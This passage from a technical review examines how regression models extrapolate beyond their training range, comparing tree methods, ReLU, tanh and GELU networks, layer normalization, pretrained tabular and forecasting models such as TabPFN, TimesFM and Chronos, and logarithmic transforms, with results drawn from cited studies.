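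The clearest gain was for one compound, a polychlorinated biphenyl less soluble than anything in the training data. Solubility falls steadily as the number of chlorine atoms in these compounds rises, and the linear leaves continued that trend. The other compounds were also unusual, but most of them probably had solubilities within the training range, where a limit on the predicted value does little harm.

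### Hyper-Trees

März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, use trees to choose the parameters of a forecasting formula instead of predicting the target itself. One such formula is the autoregressive model, which computes the next value from the previous p values:

y_t = θ₁(x_t)·y_{t−1} + θ₂(x_t)·y_{t−2} + … + θ_p(x_t)·y_{t−p}.

Boosted trees predict the coefficients θ from features such as the month or the type of shop. Training uses the chain rule to work out how each coefficient should change to reduce the error of the final forecast.

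A forecast can leave the training range even if its coefficients come from constant leaves, because the formula multiplies those coefficients by recent values. For example, a coefficient of 1.1 on the previous value turns 100 into 110, then 121, then 133. The formula can also work well without linear leaves. In one test on shop sales, März and Rasul replaced linear leaves with constant ones, and the error fell slightly, from 8.9% to 8.7%.

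They compared the method with LightGBM, with and without past values of the target among its inputs. The table gives errors in per cent for models trained on all the series in each data set:

| Data | LightGBM, no past values | LightGBM, past values | Hyper-Trees, autoregressive | Hyper-Trees, exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | 47.4 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Australian retail | 12.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
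| M3, yearly | 26.1 | 20.5 | 20.9 | 17.1 |
| Rossmann shops | 10.4 | 9.0 | 8.9 | – |
| M5, by store and department | 18.1 | 14.2 | 15.6 | – |

Exponential smoothing is a formula for updating estimates of a series' level, trend and seasonal pattern. For the yearly data, März and Rasul used a version with only a level and a linear trend.

Most of the improvement over plain LightGBM comes from including past values. Compared with LightGBM that includes them, Hyper-Trees improve by up to about three and a half points on the first three data sets and by almost nothing on Rossmann, and they do worse on M5. These errors cover entire test periods, including values well inside the training range, so they do not isolate the benefit for extrapolation.

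The method also depends on how well the formula suits the data. On the tourism data, exponential smoothing did worse than LightGBM with past values. März and Rasul suggest that this was because exponential smoothing assumed seasonal swings proportional to the level, which did not suit all the series. An unsuitable formula can also distort growth. For example, a formula that uses two past values, with coefficients 2 and −1, correctly continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 as 10, 12, 14. A formula that uses only one past value, with the last observed ratio of 4/3 as its coefficient, gives 10.7, 14.2, 19.0, which is exponential growth instead of linear.

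## What neural networks predict outside the range

An ordinary tree's prediction stays constant beyond its last threshold. A neural network's prediction may also level off, or it may rise or fall without limit, depending mainly on the network's activation function.

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

With one input and one hidden layer of m units, a ReLU network computes

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + … + a_m·max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

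Each unit is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other, so it adds one kink to the curve. To the right of the last kink, only the units with a positive w contribute, each with a slope of a·w, so the total slope stays constant.

Two units are enough for a fair approximation of x² between 1 and 2:

f(x) = 1 + 2.5·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 1.5).

This function equals x² at 1, 1.5 and 2 and exceeds it by at most 0.0625 in between. Beyond 1.5 it is the line 3.5x − 3, which gives 32 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. Its out-of-range error between 2 and 10 is 56.5%. With 100 evenly spaced kinks, the largest gap inside the range shrinks to 0.000025, but the final slope rises only from 3.5 to 3.99, so the out-of-range error is still about 52%, about the same as for the tangent to x² at x = 2.

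Adding more layers does not change this, because a ReLU layer turns a curve made of finitely many straight pieces into another such curve. In *Extrapolating from neural network models*, Pastore and Carnini (2020) fitted a network with eight ReLU units to x² between 0 and 1 and reached a mean squared error of about 0.00005. Between 1 and 2, the predictions followed a straight line and fell increasingly short of the parabola.

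The argument does not determine where the last kink lies. A network trained on inputs between 1 and 2 could have another kink at x = 5, where no training data constrains it. Ruling this out requires knowing which of the many well-fitting networks gradient descent finds.

### The linear-extrapolation theorem

Xu and colleagues answer this for an idealized network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which they count as two layers. The hidden layer is infinitely wide, the starting weights are random with a particular scaling, and gradient descent minimizes the squared error in infinitesimally small steps. Each weight then moves so little that the output changes almost exactly in proportion to the changes in the weights. Training gives the same result as a simpler method, kernel regression, whose prediction (leaving aside the random starting output) is a weighted sum over the n training inputs:

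f(x) = α₁·K(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·K(x, xₙ).

Here K is the neural tangent kernel. K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a small weight change that raises the output at xᵢ also raises the output at x. Fitting sets the numbers α so that f matches the training targets.

According to the theorem, as the inputs move away from the origin (the point where all inputs are zero) in any fixed direction, the slope of the prediction in that direction approaches a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope is within ε of this constant once the distance t from the origin is of order 1/ε, so going ten times as far makes the remaining deviation about ten times smaller.

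A rough count of kinks makes the rate plausible. Along a given direction, a unit with weight w and constant b has its kink at t = −b/w. If w and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 3.2% of the units have a kink beyond t = 10 and about 0.32% beyond t = 100, so fewer kinks remain to change the slope as t grows.

Predictions behave differently near the origin because the kinks cluster there. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) analyses the reverse situation, in which all the training inputs lie extremely far away in one direction and the new input is close to zero. In the limit, the same idealized network makes quadratic predictions near the origin, because the kinks there are almost evenly spaced and the slope can change at a nearly steady rate. This purely theoretical result is consistent with the linear one,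 but it doesn't help with growing quantities, because they move away from the origin and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the curvature matches the target's.

### Tests on curved and straight targets

To test whether finite networks behave like the idealized one, Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two or four layers under more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training data and extending outward by ten times the size of the training range. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction. R², the share of the variance in the predictions that the line accounts for, exceeded 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. (They write "always" in the main text but give the 96% figure in the appendix.) For comparison, a straight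 line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96, so a value of 0.99 indicates a straighter curve than this parabola, though the curve could still bend slightly.

The targets in these tests included quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, with one, two or eight inputs. The networks trained on inputs no larger than 1 and failed on all three kinds of target when tested on inputs as large as 10. A straight line can also be too high. One that continues √x from x = 1 with the slope at that point reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the true value is 3.16.

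With suitable training settings, the networks did extrapolate |x₁| + |x₂| + …, the sum of absolute values. This function has kinks, but it is linear along every ray from the origin, which is all the theorem requires.

A network's predictions outside the training range can be wrong even for a linear target, because they may follow a straight line with the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues prove that the idealized network, given enough examples, learns a linear target correctly everywhere if the training distribution covers a connected region that every direction from the origin passes through, such as a cube around the origin. With one input, this condition requires both positive and negative values. The functions x and max(0, x) are equal for all positive inputs, so positive examples alone cannot determine the target's values at negative inputs.

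Ordinary linear regression needs less because it cannot represent kinks. It can find the coefficients of a noiseless linear rule in d variables from d suitable examples, even if every input is positive. Xu and colleagues also show that 2d carefully chosen examples are enough for the idealized network: d inputs at right angles to each other, and their negatives.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, finite networks made small errors on linear targets when the training data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when some inputs took only positive or only negative values, or when one input stayed at 0.1 throughout training. Subtracting the average from each input can help when values all have the same sign, because it moves the origin into the middle of the data, but it cannot help with an input that never varied. Xu and colleagues use these results to explain why graph networks, which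 operate on nodes and the links between them, can extrapolate when their design already contains the nonlinear steps of a task.

### Tanh and sigmoid networks

A tanh network eventually levels off in both directions because each of its units does. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that this happens exponentially fast. To the right of a training range that ends at b, the gap between the prediction and its final level is at most C·e^(−κ(x − b)), where C and κ are positive constants.

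However, the constants C and κ depend on the weights, and a small κ can delay the plateau considerably. The single unit 100·tanh(x/100) gives 9.97 at x = 10 and 76 at x = 100. A network trained on inputs between 1 and 2 could therefore follow the line y = x far beyond its data before levelling off.

The plateau can lie far from every training target. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3, where the largest value is 9. Their sigmoid network, whose units have an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Each level is the sum of the output weights of the units still active at that end, plus a constant. A random forest, by contrast, cannot predict more than its largest training target.

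Even when the target levels off, a network that predicts a plateau can reach it too early or at the wrong height. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) gives an example from soil that settles under a load, quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards a limit. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks trained on the first two years all had in-range errors of around 2 to 3 millimetres. Over ten years, the ReLU network predicted steady further settlement and the other two levelled off, but none followed the true curve.

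### GELU networks grow on both sides

GELU, a common activation function in transformers, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is almost z for large positive z and almost zero for large negative z. We might therefore expect a GELU network to grow on one side and flatten on the other.

Rocha and colleagues show why this is usually wrong. A unit receives wx + b, so if w is negative, its growing side points to the left. Two units with weights 1 and −1 add up to

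x·Φ(x) − x·Φ(−x) = x·(Φ(x) − Φ(−x)).

The bracket approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left, so the sum grows like |x| in both directions. In their trained network, 34 of the 64 hidden units had positive weights, which gave the right-hand tail a slope of 5.50. The other 30 had negative weights, which gave the left-hand tail a slope of −5.93. At x = 200 the network returned about 1,100, but the true value is 40,000.

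They repeated the fit with five widths and three random starts for each. Of these 15 networks, 14 had outputs that grew without limit on both sides. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so the left-hand tail went flat. The same reasoning applies to ReLU units, which are also flat on only one side.

### Matching the activation to the target

If the tails of the activation function determine the prediction, we could choose an activation that resembles the target. Xu and colleagues tried this with tanh, cosine and quadratic activations, and the networks generally extrapolated well when the activation matched the target. Some of these tests were easier than they sound. For example, the tanh networks trained on inputs from −100 to 100, but tanh is within two millionths of its limits beyond ±7, so the training data already included both plateaus.

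For a quadratic target, adding layers of squaring units can make a network extrapolate worse. A network with one hidden layer of these units can represent x² exactly, and after training on inputs from −1 to 1, it extrapolated well out to 5. A network with three such layers did not extrapolate well, because squaring three times in a row produces powers up to x⁸. A term of 0.001·x⁸ changes the fit by at most 0.001 between −1 and 1, but adds about 391 at x = 5.

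Training can also fail to find the right parameters even when the network has the right form. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested "snake" units, which compute x + sin²(ax) and are designed for periodic signals. They trained a single snake unit on data from a snake function with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small fraction of the runs found a = 1, and most settled on a nearby wrong value.

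### The identity test

In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Trask, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained networks to return the number they were given. Each network had three hidden layers of eight units and was trained on numbers between −5 and 5. For each activation function, they averaged the errors of 100 networks on numbers between −20 and 20. With every nonlinear activation, the average error rose steeply on both sides of the training range.

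They also report errors for all whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. The percentages are relative to the average size of the test numbers, 500.

| Activation | Shape | Error |
|---|---|---|
| none | straight line | 0.0% |
| PReLU | two straight pieces, one with a learned slope | 2.9% |
| softplus | ReLU with a rounded corner | 7.5% |
| ReLU | zero, then a straight line | 16.7% |
| ELU | levels off on the left, straight on the right | 28.4% |
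| SELU | ELU with different constants | 73.1% |
| sigmoid | levels off on both sides | 98.6% |
| tanh | levels off on both sides | 98.7% |

Far from the origin, the error of a straight tail depends almost entirely on its slope, so the ReLU figure means the slopes were off by about a sixth on average. The tanh figure corresponds to predictions that level off at a size of 6 or 7.

Although the training data covered both directions from zero, the theorem on linear targets does not guarantee that the ReLU networks would succeed, because it applies to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and unlimited data. In a narrow network, the outermost straight piece may be fitted to a short stretch of the training range, where a slightly wrong slope adds little to the training error.

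Trask and colleagues attribute the ranking to how nonlinear each activation is. This explanation fits the two ends of the table, but not the gap between ELU and SELU, whose tails have the same form. All the networks used the same learning rate and number of training steps, which may have suited some activations better than others. Trask and colleagues took the test as a reason to design units with arithmetic operations built in.

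### How layer normalization limits the output

Many modern networks include layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose the values being normalized are w₁x + b₁, w₂x + b₂, and so on. When x is very large, the constants b hardly matter and x cancels out, so each unit's normalized value is close to its weight minus the average weight, divided by the standard deviation of the weights. The next layer receives nearly the same numbers at x = 1,000 as at x = 10,000, and the prediction levels off even if the units are ReLUs.

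Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single normalization step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its prediction, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound for all inputs. Without such a step, the average prediction grows without limit for some training sets. The bound applies to the weights that gradient descent finds. They also show that other weights can fit the training data equally well and produce unbounded predictions despite the normalization.

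Ziomek and colleagues ran small experiments with sine, linear and quadratic data. Their plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the training range, while their normalized networks quickly levelled off. Levelling off was wrong for the linear data, and the researchers acknowledge that a modeller may want a trend to continue.

They also tested how well the networks could predict a measure of proteins' structural similarity from nine physical and chemical features. The networks trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and then made predictions for larger ones. On the larger proteins, R², the share of variation in the true values that the predictions explain, was 0.50 with normalization and 0.31 without. The in-range scores were almost equal, at about 0.6 and 0.58. The network without normalization made more extreme predictions, which fits the theory.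 But XGBoost, whose predictions are also bounded, scored only 0.27 on the larger proteins, so limiting the output was not enough by itself.

### When predictions drift back to the average

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues describe another pattern in networks with many inputs, such as the pixels of a photograph. As inputs become less like the training data, the predictions often move towards the constant that minimizes the average training loss. For squared error, this constant is the mean training target. They observed this pattern on eight data sets and with three loss functions. Most of the tasks were classification, but two involved predicting numbers, including a person's age from a photograph.

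Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training makes each layer respond mainly to a few combinations of values that are common in the training data. Unusual inputs match these combinations poorly, so the signal weakens from layer to layer, and the constants inside the units increasingly determine the output. To test the role of the constants, they calculated what the network would return if the signal entering a late layer were zero. The result was close to the best constant prediction.

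Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Images of digits altered specifically to mislead the network produced stronger signals and moved the predictions away from the constant. Adding random specks to photographs of faces raised the predicted ages, and Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

This evidence has little bearing on inputs that simply become larger. Blurring or rotating a picture makes it stranger but keeps its pixel values within the usual limits, and the mathematical analysis by Kang and colleagues covers only inputs within a distance of 1 from the origin. If an input grows in a direction that the network already responds to, the signal need not weaken. In a ReLU network without added constants, for example, doubling the input exactly doubles the output.

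Kang and colleagues also assume that the true answers have roughly the same distribution in the training and test data, which makes the average a sensible fallback. The average is a poor fallback when the target grows. For example, the mean of x² between 1 and 2 is 7/3, and predicting this value from 2 to 10 gives an error of about 94%, worse than repeating the last training value. Rocha and colleagues add that a plausible constant prediction can be more dangerous than one that visibly diverges, because it arouses less suspicion.

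Outside the training range, predictions grow without limit in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization, while normalization, a bounded output or a large number of inputs favours drift toward a constant. Normalization cannot be the whole explanation for the drift, since Kang and colleagues found that the signal weakened similarly with and without it. Ziomek and colleagues point to the number of inputs. When there are many, most pairs of training examples are nearly at right angles, and the condition that guarantees unlimited growth in their theorem is rarely met.

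A regression on time, size or distance usually has few inputs, and new values larger than those in training. In that case, a plain ReLU or GELU network will most likely continue in a straight line, and a tanh, sigmoid or layer-normalized network will most likely level off. Predictions are more likely to drift towards the average when many inputs of ordinary size occur in unfamiliar combinations.

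### Combining subnetworks of different depth

Dakhmouche and Gorji argue that standard networks extrapolate poorly because they lack variety, applying the same kind of function over and over. They classify functions by the differential equations they satisfy. The exponential eˣ satisfies the first-order equation y′ = y, while sin x satisfies the second-order equation y″ = −y. A network with more units generally satisfies an equation of higher order. They therefore propose using a weighted sum of several subnetworks of different depths.

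They compared this design with a standard network, using sigmoid units and stopping training early to prevent overfitting. The table shows the mean squared error outside the training range, averaged over test windows of different lengths.

| Target | Standard network | Combined subnetworks |
|---|---|---|
| sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
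| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The error fell by 93% on the sine but only by 32% on the quadratic. Part of the gain on the sine comes from a weak baseline, since predicting zero everywhere would give an error of at most 1. On tanh, the error more than quadrupled. A standard sigmoid network already levels off as tanh does, so the extra variety was of little use.

On measurements from electricity transformers, the new design reduced the squared error by 23% in the shortest test window and by 1% in the longest, averaged over three runs. We would expect the advantage to shrink like this, given the exponential bound. Each sigmoid subnetwork eventually approaches a constant, so their sum does too, and the design cannot follow a growing target indefinitely.

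The theorem supporting variety also does not apply to the networks in the experiments. Its proof assumes that all the building blocks satisfy one linear differential equation with fixed coefficients, whatever their weights, but sigmoid units with adjustable weights do not satisfy any such equation.

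## What pretrained tabular and forecasting models predict outside the range

The networks described so far started from random weights and learned from a single data set. Pretrained models first learn from a huge number of other data sets, many of which contain curves that keep rising, level off or repeat. This gives them a default way to continue a curve when the user's examples leave the continuation open, but those examples may be unable to correct the default when it is wrong. The default suits waves and straight lines much better than fast growth.

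### Predicting without further training

TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a pretrained model for tables. *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (2026), which tests version 3.5 on chip manufacturing, describes the pretraining. Researchers generate random artificial tables, each with its own hidden rule. The network sees some rows of each table with their answers and learns to predict the answers for the remaining rows. After pretraining, a user supplies examples with known answers, along with new rows for the network to predict. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that these examples serve only as context and do not update the network's weights.

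An ideal network of this kind would average the predictions of all the rules that could have produced the artificial tables, giving more weight to rules that are common and rules that fit the examples well. Suppose the only rules were x² and 4^(x−1), equally common, and the examples between x = 1 and x = 2 were too noisy to tell them apart. At x = 3 the rules give 9 and 16, so the ideal prediction would be 12.5. If nine in ten artificial tables followed x², it would be 9.7. The user's data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of artificial tables.

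Forecasting models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos similarly train on large collections of time series, then continue a new series that the user supplies as context. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The model has about 330 million weights and processes a series in blocks of 32 values. Its pretraining data contain more than a trillion values, including Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. For each future step it returns nine quantiles, and the middle one is its forecast.

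### A sine wave and a parabola

Aguilar and colleagues tried an unspecified version of TabPFN and an early, 200-million-weight version of TimesFM on the curves from their other experiments. For the sine, the examples ran from −π to π and the test from π to 3π. For the other two curves, the examples ran from 1 to 2 and the test from 2 to 10, as before. The table shows the out-of-range errors in per cent.

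| Target | Coordinates | TabPFN | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | untransformed | 226.2 | 8.9 |
| sin x | sin x and cos x as inputs | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| x² | untransformed | 80.3 | 77.7 |
| x² | log of input and target | 85.4 | 28.3 |
| 4^(x−1) | untransformed | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 4^(x−1) | log of target | 100.0 | 29.6 |

Sine and cosine inputs help so much because they bring the test points back into the training range. For example, x = 7 has the same sine and cosine as x ≈ 0.72 (7 − 2π), so TabPFN can interpolate. Logarithms only bring the test points closer to that range. On the log scale, the training inputs for x² run from 0 to 0.69 and the test inputs from 0.69 to 2.30, so the furthest test point is still 2.3 training-range widths beyond the edge, down from eight before the transform. A least-squares line on the same log scales had an error of only 3.2%, because a line keeps its slope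 at any distance.

Aguilar and colleagues write that TabPFN clamps its predictions to the range of the training targets, but their figures suggest a looser limit. With noise, the training targets for x² reach roughly 4.5, and predicting 4.5 everywhere would give an error of about 89%. TabPFN's error was 80.3%, so its predictions averaged at least 8. That is still far below the true average of 41.3. Extending the tangent at x = 2 gives a much smaller error of 52%.

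TimesFM did well on the untransformed sine. Its context covered exactly one wave and the test covered the next, so repeating the context would have given a perfect forecast. But TimesFM also forecast a wave when the context came from the sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial, which nearly coincides with the sine between −π and π. This forecast was within 9.5% of the sine, but its error against the polynomial, which reaches about 796 at 3π, was 99.8%.

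With growing targets, the user's choice of scale determined the forecasts' order of growth. When Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM data from x² with a logarithmic target and an untransformed input, its forecasts came within 20.6% of the exponential 4^(x−1), but their error against x² exceeded 9,999%. The pretrained weights may have had little effect on this result, because TimesFM's software handles extra inputs like x with a linear regression outside the network.

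### Predictions above every known value

Unlike a random forest, TabPFN can predict above the largest training target. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) describes how version 2 divides the possible target values into bins and assigns a probability to each. The highest bin can lie above all the training targets, but the average of the distribution cannot lie above that bin. To predict 100 after training on x² for x between 1 and 2, the highest bin would have to reach about 110 standard deviations above the mean of the training targets.

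TabPFN can even overshoot badly. On the planet data that Aguilar and colleagues used to test Kepler's law, its error for the more distant planets was 27.6% when its inputs were the logarithms of distance and stellar mass, compared with 3.8% for the fitted power law. When distance was left untransformed, TabPFN's error rose to 7,188%, so its predicted orbital periods must have averaged at least 70 times the true ones.

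Scaling the inputs can also hide how far a new point lies from the data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version, released that May, that averages several predictions made from differently scaled inputs. Standard scaling preserves relative distances, but a quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the training values, so every input above the training maximum usually gets the same top rank.

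The model also uses soft clipping, which squeezes large values towards a limit. For example, we could compute z by subtracting the median from x and dividing by the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data), then apply z/√(1 + (z/3)²), which never exceeds 3. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, x = 3 becomes 2.12, x = 10 becomes 2.95 and x = 100 becomes 3.00. A network that received only these numbers could hardly distinguish 10 from 100.

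*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier versions on targets above the training range. Its tables came from 100 school word problems, each turned into a program that computes the answer for many combinations of numbers. For each problem, the models received the 102 rows with the lowest answers and predicted the answers for the 26 rows with the highest. About 96% of these answers were above every training answer, but in 82% of these rows all the main inputs stayed within their training ranges. The test therefore measures how well the models predict large outputs more than how well they handle unfamiliar inputs.

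TabPFN v2.5 had a median R² of 0.76, compared with −1.34 for v2 and −1.67 for always predicting the largest training target. A negative R² is worse than always predicting the average of the test targets. No method whose predictions stay within the range of the training targets could have reached 0.76 here, so v2.5 must have predicted values well beyond that range. A least-squares quadratic did better, reaching 0.94.

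TabPFN v2.5 also rarely found the underlying rule. After rounding, it got 7.8% of the high answers exactly right, compared with 39.5% when Cheng and colleagues chose the test rows at random. Giving it 16 times as many rows raised its accuracy by 22.5 points on the random test rows but by only 0.4 points on the high answers. The smaller tables usually contained enough information to find the rule, since symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, got 76.1% of the high answers exactly right.

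GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, also received the rows as text. It got 39.2% of the high answers exactly right, but its median R² was −1.25. It solved about a third of the problems completely and gave no correct answer for most of the others. The prompts named the public collection the problems came from, so the model may have recognized some of the problems.

### Forecasts of rising series

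Forecasting models also rescale their context. The original Chronos divides a series by its typical size and rounds the results to a fixed set of values (Cherif, 2026, *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*). Its forecasts can exceed the highest value in the context, but not the largest value in that set after conversion back to the original scale. According to Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 removes a linear trend from strongly trending series and uses a reversible normalization, which puts the forecasts back on the original scale. Its forecasts can therefore also exceed the highest value in the context.

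Cherif tested how much of a trend Chronos-Bolt, a later and faster variant, continues. He generated series with a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, and forecast 24 steps ahead. He divided the slope of each forecast by the true slope, so a ratio of 1 means the slope is correct and 0 means the forecast is flat. He also tested two classical forecasting methods, Theta and exponential smoothing with a linear trend.

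| True trend | Exponential smoothing | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 1.019 | 0.655 | 0.796 |
| levelling off | 1.341 | 1.161 | 0.485 |
| exponential | 0.982 | 0.670 | 0.359 |

Chronos-Bolt rose only about a third as fast as the exponential trend. Cherif calls this shrinkage, meaning that the forecast's slope is closer to zero than the trend's. Shrinkage does not require pretraining, since Theta followed even less of the linear trend. Cherif tested only small versions of Chronos but expects larger ones to behave the same way.

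Underestimating a slope can help when trends do not last. Cherif tested methods on 36 real series and divided each method's errors by the errors that a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle, made on past data. On series with weaker trends, the average scaled error was 0.98 for Chronos-Bolt and 1.67 for exponential smoothing. On series with stronger trends, it was 1.39 for Chronos-Bolt and 1.64 for exponential smoothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. On monthly milk production, which has a strong and steady trend, exponential smoothing did better, with 0.46 against 0.74 for Chronos-Bolt.

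However, the split by trend strength does not isolate growth, because slow wandering also raises the trend score. Exchange rates, for example, scored 0.99 out of 1, although no method forecast them well.

A newer version, Chronos-2, continues noiseless straight lines almost perfectly. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave it 208 values and compared its forecast of the next 48 with the true values. On straight lines, its error was about 1% of the error from predicting the past average. On exponentials, it was 24%, and the true steps from one value to the next were on average 1.9 times as large as the forecast steps. Two other models, Moirai and Toto, also underestimated exponential growth.

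One possible explanation is that normalization squashes the exponential shape so much that the network cannot recover it. Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested this by training Chronos-2 further on exponential series. This cut the percentage error on such series by more than half, so normalization does not make exponential growth impossible to forecast. But when they trained the model on all 28 kinds of series in their test together, the overall gains were small. They suspect a limit in the architecture but acknowledge that longer or different training might help.

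Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 simulated series, because pretrained models may already have seen public test data. In a survey they cite, only about 6% of 401 data sets used to evaluate such models were absent from every model's pretraining data. In forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times the best method's for every combination of process and series length. Each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best for at least one combination. The worst classical results came from series with only two seasonal cycles, which were too short for the automatic methods to fit a seasonal pattern.

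This advantage disappeared at longer horizons. One simulated process followed an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. Ebrahim and colleagues ran three pretrained models out to steps 25 to 48. All three predicted a decline over those steps, although the true level stayed flat and repeating the last value would have been nearly right.

Results conflict on whether pretrained models beat simple baselines on data from running computer systems. Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* that pretrained models did worse than both a seasonal naive forecast and a linear model that learns as new data arrive. *This Time is Different* (2025), which introduces Toto, reports that TimesFM 2.0 and the larger of two Chronos-Bolt models had errors about a quarter to a third lower than a naive forecast on five kinds of monitoring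 data. It included no other simple baseline, so it does not contradict the finding about the linear model.

Dakhmouche and Gorji cite the negative result as evidence that pretrained models struggle to extrapolate over long ranges. But Toner and colleagues suggest that the cause is sudden spikes in the cloud data. A spike can spoil a forecast even one step ahead, so the result is weak evidence about how these models continue a steady rise.

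## Logarithmic and power transforms of inputs and targets

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, which is enough to straighten two common kinds of growth. A power law has the form y = a·x^b, where a and x are positive. Taking logs of both sides gives

log y = log a + b·log x.

This is a straight line in log x, and its slope is the exponent b. An exponential has the form y = a·e^(bx), so

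log y = log a + b·x.

This is a straight line in x itself, with the growth rate b as its slope. A power law therefore needs the log of both the input and the target to become linear, while an exponential needs only the log of the target. For example, with natural logs, y = 4^(x−1) becomes log y = 1.386x − 1.386.

### Least squares and networks on the same logs

Aguilar and colleagues compared least squares with their tanh network on two power laws. One was the noisy x² of the running example. The other was Kepler's third law, in the planet data described earlier. If T is a planet's orbital period in years, a its distance from its star in Earth–Sun distances and M the star's mass in solar masses, the law is T² = a³/M, or

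log T = 1.5·log a − 0.5·log M.

The table gives errors in per cent.

| Model | x², in range | x², out of range | Planets, in range | Planets, out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, raw values | 1.2 | 85.1 | 6.9 | 79.0 |
| Network, logs | 1.4 | 83.3 | 4.4 | 60.9 |
| Least squares, logs | 1.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Logs barely helped the network on x², because tanh units level off on a log scale too. Its 83.3% error means its predictions averaged about 7 between x = 2 and x = 10 (if none were too high), where the true average is 41.3. Logs help only models that continue in a straight line beyond the training range. Ordinary trees don't, and taking the log of x doesn't change how they split the data.

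The same thing happened in a simulated chemical reaction whose speed depends on the product of two concentrations. When Aguilar and colleagues supplied that product as an input, least squares made no error outside the training range. The network's error was 16.9% with the product and 24.4% without it.

A ReLU network would eventually follow a straight line on the log scale, but the slope must also be right. In the identity test of Trask and colleagues, the slopes of ReLU networks were off by about a sixth on average. If a network continued x² from x = 2 with an exponent of 2.33 instead of 2, its prediction at x = 10 would be 71% too high.

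Taking logs cannot make up for a missing input either. Without the star's mass, the least-squares error on the distant planets rose to 21.2%, and with the mass included but untransformed, it was 14.1%. The 3.8% error may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. Astronomers often calculate a planet's distance from its measured period using Kepler's law, so the fit may partly recover a formula used to produce the catalogue.

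### A network with log time

One recent experiment seems to contradict this lesson. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, used the exact solution for a one-metre rod that starts at 20 °C and has one end suddenly raised to 80 °C. They trained on data from 100 to 900 seconds after the jump and tested mainly at 90 and 910 seconds.

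The earlier time is harder because the temperatures change faster towards the start. The fastest rate of change anywhere in the rod is roughly proportional to 1/t, so it is about ten times as high at 10 seconds as at 100. Per unit of log t, that rate is about the same at both times, so log time spreads the changes evenly.

The model was a physics-informed neural network, whose training also penalizes violations of the heat equation. Besides log time, Yadav and colleagues added a formula that guaranteed the correct temperatures at both ends of the rod, and they trained the network in stages, gradually extending the period over which it had to satisfy the equation. With all three changes, its R² rose from 0.604 to 0.99973 at 90 seconds and from 0.969 to 0.99995 at 910 seconds. They report no separate test of each change, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from log time.

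Unlike an ordinary regressor, the network was also penalized during training for violating the heat equation before 100 seconds and for errors in the starting temperature. The equation therefore constrained its predictions at 90 seconds, where it had no temperature data. The result shows that log time can make a known equation easier to learn, which is a different task from continuing a trend from data alone. Even with this constraint, R² fell to 0.959 at 75 seconds.

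Yadav and colleagues' second model was a recurrent network that worked forwards or backwards in small time steps and did not use the heat equation. They gave it √t instead of t because heat penetrates the rod to a depth proportional to √t. Its R² at 90 seconds rose from 0.818 to 0.983, but they again made other changes at the same time, giving errors near the ends of the rod up to six times the normal weight and damping each step to stop errors from building up.

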